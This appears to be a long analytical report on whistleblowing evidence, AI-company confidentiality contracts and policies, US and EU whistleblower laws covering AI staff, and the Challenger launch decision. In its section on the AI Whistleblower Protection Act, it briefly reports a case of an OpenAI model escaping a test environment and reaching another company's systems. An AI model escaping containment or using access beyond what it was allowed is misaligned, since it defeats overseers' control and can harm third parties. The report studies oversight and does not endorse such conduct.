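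## What laws, hotlines and rewards did in company records

Court files, regulators' databases and hotline logs record what employees and companies did, so studies that use them depend less on memory and candor than surveys do. These records cover cash rewards, company hotlines and laws against retaliation. Each of these measures might lead more people to report, protect those who do from retaliation, or cause a company to change its decision. A measure can have one of these effects without the others. For example, a hotline may collect hundreds of reports that managers ignore, and a court may compensate a dismissed employee years after the company went ahead with its plan.

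Reports are easier to count than retaliation or changed decisions. Employers seldom admit to retaliation, and a company that quietly fixes a problem may leave no record that it changed its decision.

### Who exposes large frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, dropped those that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud. In 64 cases, the company's own managers or directors did. Employees exposed 17 percent of the other 152, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13 percent, auditors about 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent.

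Dyck and colleagues studied 27 employees in detail, 10 of whom concealed their identities. Of the 17 whose names became known, 14 said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Many told reporters they would not come forward again.

Seventeen people are too few to estimate a precise rate. All of them exposed a fraud that became public, so the data leave out employees who kept quiet and those who persuaded their company to stop early. The data also leave out some well-known objectors, such as Sherron Watkins, who is often called the Enron whistleblower. Dyck and colleagues credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal instead, because its reporting had already started the scandal.

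### Making it safer or more profitable to report

An ideal test of how much the fear of dismissal matters would change only the cost of losing a job. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) came close by studying large increases in unemployment benefits. Higher benefits make dismissal less damaging, but they do not make a workplace more dangerous or a regulator more attentive. In the decision rule *p* × *V* > *q* × *C*, higher benefits lower *C*, the cost of punishment, and should not change the other terms.

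After benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the additional complaints were not mostly baseless. The effects were concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. Workers who complained only once dismissal had become less costly must have thought complaining could achieve something, so it was fear that had kept them quiet before.

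Another version of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that complaints would increase by 36.9 percent if a law completely protected whistleblowers from losing their jobs. If so, workers currently do not make about 27 percent of the complaints they would make under such a law. The figure is extrapolated from the effect of higher benefits, which replace only part of a lost salary. It also omits harms that benefits cannot compensate for, including shunning and a damaged reputation, so it may understate how many people stay silent because of retaliation.

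Employees may have other reasons to avoid regulators. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) notes that many do not know that regulators have whistleblowing programs, or doubt that anyone would investigate a tip.

Rewards increase what employees gain by reporting wrongdoing. The drug-company whistleblowers sued under the US False Claims Act, which entitles successful whistleblowers to 15 to 30 percent of the money the government recovers. Such suits are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the healthcare frauds in their sample but only 14 percent of those in other industries. Frivolous suits were no more common in healthcare. But healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, and the comparison covers few cases.

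*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides a better test, using 5,138 whistleblower lawsuits filed under the act from 1994 to 2012. In that period, appeals courts in three regions issued decisions that raised whistleblowers' expected rewards, for example by giving them more power to negotiate settlements. Dey and colleagues compared the lower courts in those regions with courts elsewhere, before and after each decision. The affected courts received 6.9 percent more suits. The Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average suit, and slightly more suits ended in a settlement. If the larger rewards had mainly attracted baseless claims, the department would probably have dropped them sooner.

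Dey and colleagues found no fall in the share of whistleblowers who had first reported the problem internally, although critics also argue that rewards tempt employees to bypass their companies. The 6.9 percent increase is much smaller than the healthcare gap, perhaps because the courts only improved an existing reward, whereas most employees outside healthcare had none. The study covers only three decisions, so another change in those regions could have affected the result.

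### Whether the law prevented retaliation

Dey and colleagues also read the complaints of 897 employees who had reported internally before suing. According to these employees, companies fired 37 percent of them, harassed 16 percent, threatened 10 percent and demoted 6 percent. Only about 20 percent described no retaliation, close to the three in 17 that Dyck and colleagues found, a figure that also comes from the accusers.

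Public records suggest less lasting harm. Dey and colleagues matched whistleblowers with people of the same gender and a similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. One to ten years after the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' estimated annual income was $5,500 to $6,500 (7 to 9 percent) lower, and they were not noticeably more likely to have divorced or gone bankrupt. However, the researchers estimated each person's income from the median in their neighborhood, so someone who took a large pay cut without moving would seem to have lost nothing.

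Online career profiles of 89 of the whistleblowers showed an average gap of 1.1 years before the next job. That job was at least as good as the old one in 52 percent of cases. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep a profile, which would make these figures too favorable.

Dey and colleagues compared these losses with an expected reward of about $140,000. They multiplied an 18.5 percent chance of a settlement by the average settlement of $3.8 million and the whistleblower's typical share of 20 percent. But more than four in five suits did not settle, so most of these whistleblowers probably received nothing, and those who were paid waited four years on average.

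The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, forbids publicly traded companies to retaliate against employees who report fraud and requires their audit committees to accept anonymous complaints about accounting. Dyck and colleagues saw no sign that it encouraged employees to come forward. Of the frauds that came to light through someone other than management, employees exposed 18 percent before the act and 13 percent afterward.

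Employees' share fell largely because auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent over the same period, probably as a result of other reforms. Among the frauds that auditors did not expose, employees' share barely changed, from about 19 percent before the act to 17 percent after it, so the drop does not mean the act discouraged them.

The act may have done little because employees who invoked it nearly always lost. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined every decision the US Department of Labor made on claims under the act in its first three years, more than 700 in all. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates the claims first, resolved 361 and found for the employee in 13, or 3.6 percent. Administrative judges, who hear appeals, found for the employee in six of 93.

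Most employees lost before anyone decided whether the company had retaliated. OSHA rejected about two thirds of claims because they did not meet the act's legal requirements, and the judges rejected 95 percent on such grounds. A third of those who lost before the judges had missed a 90-day deadline, which Congress has since extended to 180 days. Others worked for a private subsidiary or contractor of a public company, or had reported fraud in general rather than fraud against shareholders. In the very few cases where judges considered whether the report had led to the punishment, employees won more than half the time.

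A low success rate can also mean that many claims are weak, as corporate defense lawyers told the Center for Public Integrity (2010), or that employers settle the strong ones. Moberly's breakdown makes weak facts a less convincing explanation, since so few decisions were decided on the facts. The rate had not improved by June 2010, when the Labor Department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066, according to the Center.

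In February 2024, the Supreme Court eased employees' burden of proof in these cases. An employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment, but not that the employer meant to retaliate, according to Hunton's *SCOTUS Holding Reinforces Employee-Friendly SOX Whistleblower Burden*. The ruling would not have helped the many employees in Moberly's data who missed the deadline or fell outside the act's coverage.

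Claims about physical safety have fared no better at OSHA. Between the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and August 9, 2020, the agency received 1,744 complaints from workers who said their employers had punished them for raising concerns about the virus. It opened investigations into one in five and resolved 35, according to a worker advocacy group's report summarized by Khayyat (2020) in *Today's News & Commentary*. Some of the unresolved complaints were only weeks old, but a worker who has just lost a job needs an answer within weeks.

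None of these studies measured how often companies retaliated before and after a law took effect. They show that employees rarely won, which gives employers little reason to fear the law. But a company might still have held back from firing someone because its lawyers advised caution.

### Whether companies changed course

Of the 897 employees who reported internally before suing, 60 percent said the company had ignored the problem, 10 percent said it had tried to cover it up, and only 6 percent said it had opened an investigation. Like the interviews with drug-company whistleblowers, these figures mostly leave out companies that fixed the problem.

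Hotlines accounted for only 2 to 4 percent of these employees' internal reports. Most of the employees had gone to their supervisor or to top management. To explain the low share, Dey and colleagues suggested that hotlines may have resolved the cases they received, or that many private companies did not have one. A 2020 study by Soltes, which they cite, found obstacles to using the hotline, such as wrong phone numbers or broken websites, at 20 percent of 250 companies.

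The best evidence for hotlines is *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), which analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer major lawsuits and fewer government fines, and paid less when they did. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a post by the two economists on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives figures from an earlier version of the study. Companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical difference between companies) had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years, and their settlements totaled 20.4 percent less.

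Stubben and Welch concluded that reports help managers deal with problems before they grow. Managers often treat a rise in reports as a sign of trouble. If trouble were the main reason reports vary, companies with more reports should face more lawsuits, so the result counts against that explanation.

Other explanations fit the same numbers. A well-run company may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue, even if the reports achieve nothing. Employees who trust their managers may use the hotline when others would call a lawyer. A company that learns of a complaint early could settle with the person who made it without changing the practice behind the complaint. The records include lawsuits and fines but don't show what managers decided after reading a report.

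The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells hotlines. In *Strength in Numbers* (2018), the company told customers that companies with more internal reports had fewer external ones, but Stubben and Welch's own summary described no link between the two. According to the same document, computer companies received 5.55 reports per 1,000 employees, compared with 19.87 in pharmaceuticals and 26.01 in utilities. At the computer industry's rate, a company of Anthropic's size, with about 5,300 employees, would receive about 29 reports a year on every subject from harassment to theft, and few would be likely to concern the safety of a model.

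Workplace injury rates show more directly whether companies changed their behavior. US employers can generally fire a worker without giving a reason. In the 1970s, state courts began to make an exception, forbidding employers from firing workers for claiming injury compensation or, later, for whistleblowing. Fifteen states had adopted this exception by 1980 and 42 by 1990. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) compared injury rates in states that had adopted it with rates in states that had not yet.

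The exception reduced injuries and illnesses by 11 to 13 percent, starting the year after a state adopted it. Employers also complied better with safety regulations, which suggests that they had removed hazards, not just that workers had stopped reporting injuries. Johnson and colleagues attributed about 14 percent of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1980 and 1994 to the exception.

The penalty for retaliation made a large difference. Under the exception, a dismissed worker could win punitive damages, which can far exceed lost pay. Protections that state legislatures passed were usually weaker, and they clearly reduced injuries only where violations brought heavy penalties. The federal ban on punishing workers who complain to OSHA carries no fine.

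Unions also strengthened the effect. Injuries fell much more at unionized employers than at others, and less in states whose laws had weakened unions. Johnson and colleagues reasoned that unions tell workers about their rights and help them file claims, so unionized employers have more reason to expect a claim after an accident. The finding supports the idea that legal protection works better with a coalition than alone.

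The main difficulty is that the exception protected compensation claims as well as whistleblowing. Employers usually pay higher insurance premiums when their workers claim more often, so they may have made workplaces safer to save money, not because they listened to warnings. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* suggests that complaints themselves play a role, because it found that workplaces became less safe when workers were deterred from complaining.

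### From fraud to disputed forecasts

Nearly all of this evidence concerns conduct that an investigator could check against a rule, such as a company billing for a treatment it never gave. Many AI safety objections rest instead on disputed estimates of future harm.

Dyck and colleagues excluded 14 lawsuits over optimistic statements that later proved wrong, because the companies could not have known the outcome when they made them. That made sense in a study of fraud, but an AI company that releases a model after underestimating its dangers might be in the same position as those companies. We can therefore learn little from their figures about employees who think a forecast is too optimistic.

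Rewards are particularly hard to adapt to AI safety warnings. Under the False Claims Act, whistleblowers receive a share of the money the government recovers. An employee who persuades a company to delay a dangerous release has prevented a loss, so there is no recovered money to share. A reward for safety warnings would have to be based on something else, such as a panel's judgment of how useful the warning was, and employees would find that harder to predict than a percentage.

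Legal protection has a similar gap. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act now covers its employees, but it mainly protects reports of fraud and violations of securities rules. Moberly found that officials turned away employees who had reported real fraud of a kind the law didn't cover. They would have had even less reason to protect someone who reported that a model had a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster.

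Hotlines can accept a report of a 5 percent risk, but the usual ways of judging hotlines would count it as a failure. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) compares companies on measures including how many reports they substantiate and how quickly they close cases. An investigator can't substantiate a 5 percent risk the way they can substantiate a theft. A company could instead record whether someone competent reviewed the argument, what they concluded, and whether the release plan changed as a result.

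The evidence on fear applies better to AI companies, because fear depends on what an employee could lose, not on what they report. A researcher who would lose a job for predicting an accident has the same reason to stay silent as a worker who would lose one for reporting a missing guard. The size of the effect could be quite different, though. Unemployment benefits replace part of an ordinary wage for some months, but they would barely affect someone who could lose millions of dollars in unvested stock.

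The injury study is the closest in subject to AI safety, since it shows employers reducing physical danger. But injuries happen every year and soon raise an employer's costs, so companies can learn which precautions pay off and researchers can compare states. A company that releases a risky model may face no costs for years, and if the feared accident is rare enough, researchers may never have enough accidents to compare.

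Some AI safety concerns do involve a checkable fact. An employee may be unable to prove that a model is dangerous but able to prove that the company skipped a test it told customers it had run. A report of that false statement would be much closer to the frauds in these records, and an investigator could confirm it. But managers could then simply correct the statement and release the model anyway.

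## Contracts, company policies and laws covering AI staff

Suppose a researcher at an AI company believes an upcoming release is legal but reckless. Managers have heard the objection and decided to go ahead. The researcher wants to show the worrying test results to an outside evaluator, an independent organization that examines AI models for dangers. None of the main contracts, company policies or laws clearly protects the researcher for doing so, although several would protect the researcher for taking the same results to a government official.

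### OpenAI's exit papers

Until May 2024, OpenAI could make departing employees choose between criticizing the company and keeping equity they had already earned. The equity terms required anyone who left to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days or lose their vested units. The release included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and people who signed could not reveal that it existed. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from tender offers.

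The secrecy made refusing to sign harder. Former employees could not openly discuss the agreement, so none of them knew how many others had refused or would refuse if they were not alone. In Chwe's terms, the agreement prevented common knowledge among them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He has said that this was about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

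The news site Vox described the exit terms on May 17, 2024. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision allowing it to do so should not have been in its documents and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his. The company also released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, except where it had also promised not to disparage them.

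His refusal succeeded, but no court or internal channel forced the change. Sayidali and colleagues credited media coverage. OpenAI gave up a contract term that had become embarrassing, which is much easier than giving up a product release. If OpenAI really had never taken back any equity, the threat alone may have kept people quiet for years.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids companies to impede people from reporting securities violations to it. In July 2024, insiders alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's permission before giving information to regulators, and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such disclosures, according to Transformer, and published its whistleblowing policy a few months later.

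OpenAI has since told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that it uses non-disparagement clauses only when they bind both sides. Anthropic used to include such clauses in severance agreements and some contracts outside the US. It began removing them in 2024 and says it never tied them to vested equity.

Under OpenAI's current terms, the researcher could resign and call the release reckless without losing vested equity. But the company's confidentiality clauses can limit public disclosure, so handing over the test results would still be risky.

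### What company policies offer

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. This definition is broad enough to cover a release that breaks no law. Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI can take a concern to its Compliance team or use an anonymous "Integrity Line," through which Compliance can reply without learning who they are. The policy explicitly covers former employees only in an appendix on the European Union.

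OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from safety concerns. For misconduct, investigators gather documents and interview people. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, Compliance asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Compliance can then refer the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, or conclude that it is a business decision the company is already handling properly. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation, and the company sets no deadline for it.

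In the researcher's case, Compliance could therefore close the matter after finding that the right executives had seen the test results, without deciding whether those executives were correct. The release could also happen before the review ended.

The policy protects employees who report to government bodies, including Congress, even if they don't tell OpenAI first. But it lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct, so the researcher could take the test results to a senator but might be dismissed for showing them to an evaluator. Working with evaluators as part of the job may not protect the researcher. One of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in a disputed case in fall 2026 had been a point of contact for an evaluator, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026).

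Anthropic's published policy is narrower and covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), employees and board members can report anonymously through software from NAVEX. Reports go to the executive in charge of the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. Research partners and evaluation organizations also seem able to use the channel.

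If the release complied with the scaling policy, the researcher would have nothing to report under these rules. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements, but the anonymous channel is specifically for violations.

Other companies have published less. Anthropic and three other companies answered the Future of Life Institute's questions about their rules before Anthropic released its policy.

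| Company | Concerns covered | Anonymous reports | Protection for reports to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Illegal conduct, breaches of its safety framework, other credible safety concerns, pressure to suppress concerns | Yes, with technical safeguards | "Full" |
| Anthropic | All of these, plus misleading statements about AI capabilities | Yes, with technical safeguards | "Full" |
| Google DeepMind | Same as Anthropic | Yes, with technical safeguards | "Full" |
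| xAI | Illegal conduct only | Yes, but no safeguards specified | Regulators only |

All four said their investigators could examine senior managers and hire outside experts without management's approval. Two said they protected former employees, academic partners and suppliers as well as current staff and contractors.

These answers may be too favorable. The question about outsiders gave journalists, civil-society groups and regulators as examples. OpenAI answered "full," but the passage it cited protects only disclosures to government agencies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also answered "full," but nobody outside the companies can fully check their answers because some or all of their policies are private.

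Even a generous policy may be hard to enforce. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that a company's promise not to retaliate may give employees no new legal rights. It also finds no way for OpenAI employees to appeal how the company resolved their concerns.

### The campaign for publication

In July 2025, AIWI began urging AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and more than 35 people and organizations joined the call. OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024, and Anthropic followed in December 2025. By then, xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral had published only fragments or nothing. Google DeepMind points to Google's public code of conduct but keeps several internal policies private.

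Publishing a policy lets outsiders find its weaknesses. AIWI sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the company's original three-page policy and judged that the 13-page replacement at least partly addressed eight of them. OpenAI said it had already been revising the policy, so AIWI's feedback may not have prompted all of these changes.

Employees also benefit if they can read the rules without asking for them. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when someone took training on internal whistleblowing, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. If this single account is accurate, an employee at that company could reveal an interest in reporting just by trying to learn how.

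AIWI also wants companies to publish results, such as how many reports they receive, how many whistleblowers complain of retaliation and how many later leave. These figures would help with the selection problem because they would include concerns that never reached the news. No major AI company publishes them, though Anthropic has committed to monitoring how well its policy works. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54 percent published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

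Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that an unnamed company sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, even though AIWI had offered its help before and after the launch. Koch said he remained comfortable with AIWI's legal position. Only AIWI has described the letter, so it is hard to tell whether the company objected to the demand for publication or to the way AIWI contacted its staff.

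### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first US state law to include protections written for AI whistleblowers. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They may not punish certain employees, or use contracts to silence them, for reporting either of the following:

- a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk
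- a violation of SB 53's own rules on transparency and safety

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An employee who is certain that a release will injure 40 people is therefore not covered by the first provision, but one who sees a 2 percent chance of 1,000 deaths might be, if a court agrees that the risk is material.

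The second provision could be more useful in practice. SB 53 requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who finds that the company skipped a promised test can report a violation without proving that anyone is in danger. However, the company writes the framework and can weaken it as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

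These protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." That probably includes a safety researcher but not a sales engineer who hears about a failed test. Other employees can still rely on an older California law that protects reports of suspected illegal conduct.

The limits were controversial. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence models*, records major amendments on September 5, 2025, 24 days before the governor signed it. SB 1047, which he had vetoed the year before, defined employees more broadly, to include contractors. It also set a lower bar for what they could disclose, according to Transformer.

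SB 53 gives the employees it covers stronger help than the laws under which most Sarbanes-Oxley claims failed. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. A court can also order temporary relief during the case, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees into silence. Such relief could matter a great deal to an objector who would otherwise wait years for a decision.

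Companies above the revenue threshold must also offer an anonymous reporting channel. They must give monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone accused in the report. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy does not mention the monthly updates or quarterly reports, though the company may provide them in practice.

If the feared harm were large enough, SB 53 would protect the researcher in the example when reporting it to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. It does not protect disclosures to an outside evaluator.

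### European Union rules

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers many more people than SB 53 does, including former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and those who help someone report. The directive also applies to violations of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In November 2025, the EU launched a secure tool for reporting concerns about AI companies, according to Transformer.

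A report must concern a possible breach of EU law, but the person making it does not have to be certain that a breach occurred. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a researcher could argue that releasing a model recklessly may break the law. The invented case is therefore easier to bring under the EU rules than under a US law that covers only fraud, although it would be harder if the release were clearly legal.

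The EU rules can also protect someone who goes public. According to OpenAI's appendix, this protection may apply if the company or authorities failed to act on an earlier report in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if going to the authorities would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

These rules do not clearly cover a private conversation with an evaluator, because the evaluator is neither part of the company nor a public authority, and the conversation does not make anything public. In an emergency, the researcher might have clearer protection for telling a newspaper than for privately asking an expert whether the danger was real. A researcher employed in California could not count on protection in either case.

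### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Americans outside California have no comparable law for AI safety. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that escaped a test environment and reached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. They argue that the law might not have protected an employee who had warned the government about this risk beforehand, because most US laws that protect whistleblowers at private companies cover only specific kinds of wrongdoing.

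The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill that Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Congress, would fill much of this gap. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security flaws that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. The danger would not have to meet a minimum number of deaths or injuries, and whoever reports it would need only a reasonable belief.

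Employees could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, their supervisors or colleagues with authority to act. Covering internal reports matters because, as AIWI points out, the main anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial law, do not protect people who report only inside their company.

A dismissed employee would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department made no final decision within 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back, double back pay and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first.

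Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond." They argue that an employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A company could cite almost any response, such as a meeting or an extra test, as evidence that the employee had no protection. In the invented case, managers considered the objection before rejecting it, so the company would have an obvious defense.

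The bill also does not explicitly cover equity. Suppose an employee who earns $400,000 a year is illegally dismissed, spends two years out of work, and forfeits $10 million in unvested stock. Double back pay would come to $1.6 million, but the employee might not recover the stock, because courts have not settled how to treat unvested equity in such cases. The bill has no specific protection for the immigration status of visa-dependent employees, either.

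Like SB 53, the bill would protect the researcher for telling a government official but not for telling an evaluator. It also would not protect the evaluator's staff against retaliation by the AI company, because the company does not employ them. Gitau and colleagues suggest covering anyone with access to a nonpublic AI system under a written agreement. They also suggest protecting public disclosure when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent and serious.

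The bill has made little progress on its own. In May 2026, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to a Senate committee a year earlier. In June, Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. A draft called the Great American AI Act also contained whistleblower protections. None of these proposals had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. If the original bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

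In the meantime, twenty House Democrats have asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Congress is also considering three broader AI safety bills, none of which would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. If one of them passes, California could keep any stronger protections it has.

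### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to control what employees tell outsiders. In explaining its policy, OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets and argues that its technology affects US national security. A detailed description of how a model fails could help an attacker exploit the failure. Test results may also reveal training methods that competitors want to copy. According to Transformer, executives worry that employees could leak trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing and make their companies unmanageable.

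Trust inside the company also matters for safety, because researchers might write more guarded drafts or stop recording their doubts if any colleague could send a draft risk assessment to an outsider. The employee who sends it may also have misunderstood a test result that the rest of the team could have explained.

Critics reply that confidentiality lets companies hide the evidence outsiders need to judge them. The June 2024 Right to Warn letter said that broad confidentiality agreements kept its signers from voicing concerns. Koch argued that a company left to police itself shares only what it wants to. Letting staff warn the government may not solve this if officials lack the expertise to assess the warning.

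Companies have a strong case for keeping model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work), unpatched security flaws and training methods secret. Their case is much weaker for hiding that they shortened a test or ignored its result. It is also weaker when the information goes to an evaluator that already examines the company's models under a secrecy agreement. A law could protect employees who give safety evidence to such an evaluator, but not if they hand over weights or training methods. Companies might respond by choosing friendlier evaluators or giving them less access, so the law would probably also need minimum standards for independence and access.

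For now, the researcher could use Third Opinion, a service run by AIWI that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without sharing confidential information. An expert could explain whether a certain kind of test failure would normally justify a delay, but could not check the company's actual results.

Evaluators may soon have a larger role. Koch reported that in September 2026 OpenAI signed a White House accord that commits AI companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The White House has since given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Altman has also called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. Such access could get the researcher's test results to an evaluator without anyone having to leak them, provided the company does not choose which results the evaluator sees.

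## Two withdrawn objections, Challenger in 1986 and the OpenAI board in 2023

On the evening of January 27, 1986, the rocket maker Morton Thiokol advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning, but withdrew the advice before midnight. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Three days later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal, signed a letter demanding Altman's return. The main participants in both cases testified under oath, whereas most people who withdraw an objection never have to explain why.

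### The night before Challenger

Thiokol built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters in sections and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings to stop hot gas from escaping. A leak could destroy the shuttle. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time, and the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F.

Thiokol's engineers in Utah explained the danger to NASA by teleconference, according to testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, said that a cold O-ring hardens and takes longer to seal its joint. He later compared this to shoving a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. On a launch at 53°F, a large amount of soot had leaked past the first of the two rings in a joint. Someone on the line pointed out that soot had also leaked on one at 75°F. When others asked Boisjoly to quantify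 the danger, he said he had no data to do so.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended not launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing. Thompson walked up to the managers and sketched the joint again on a pad, but stopped when he saw he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, then gave up too. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend the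 launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favor of it.

When the teleconference resumed at about 11 p.m., Thiokol's program manager read out the new recommendation. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

Thiokol had retracted its objection, but Boisjoly and Thompson had only stopped voicing theirs. Boisjoly believed managers were entitled to decide once they had heard the engineers, so he saw no point in continuing. It looked to NASA as if the whole company had changed its mind. William Lucas, who ran the NASA center responsible for the boosters, testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it. The officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute.

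Thiokol may have had more power than its managers realized. Hardy had already said he would not overrule the company, so repeating its original advice would probably have stopped the launch. If even one person had objected when NASA asked for disagreement, that might also have stopped it, because it would have shown that the engineers had not changed their minds.

### Pressure or normal practice

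The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Lund's testimony supports this. Thiokol normally had to prove that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove that they would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. He realized only several days later that the burden of proof had switched.

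The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the disaster, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that the managers followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. For years, engineers and managers had found damaged O-rings, studied them and judged the damage acceptable, which made each new case less alarming. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Flight reviews routinely involved hard questioning, and NASA gave little weight to an engineer's worry without numbers to support it. On her account, Thiokol's argument failed because it did not meet the usual standard.

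The Rogers Commission found evidence for part of this. It wrote that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognize the joint problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Mulloy had waived a launch restriction related to the O-rings for six flights in a row. Hardy testified that the teleconference resembled many earlier discussions, and NASA officials said they had rejected the engineers' advice because the data "didn't hold together," according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

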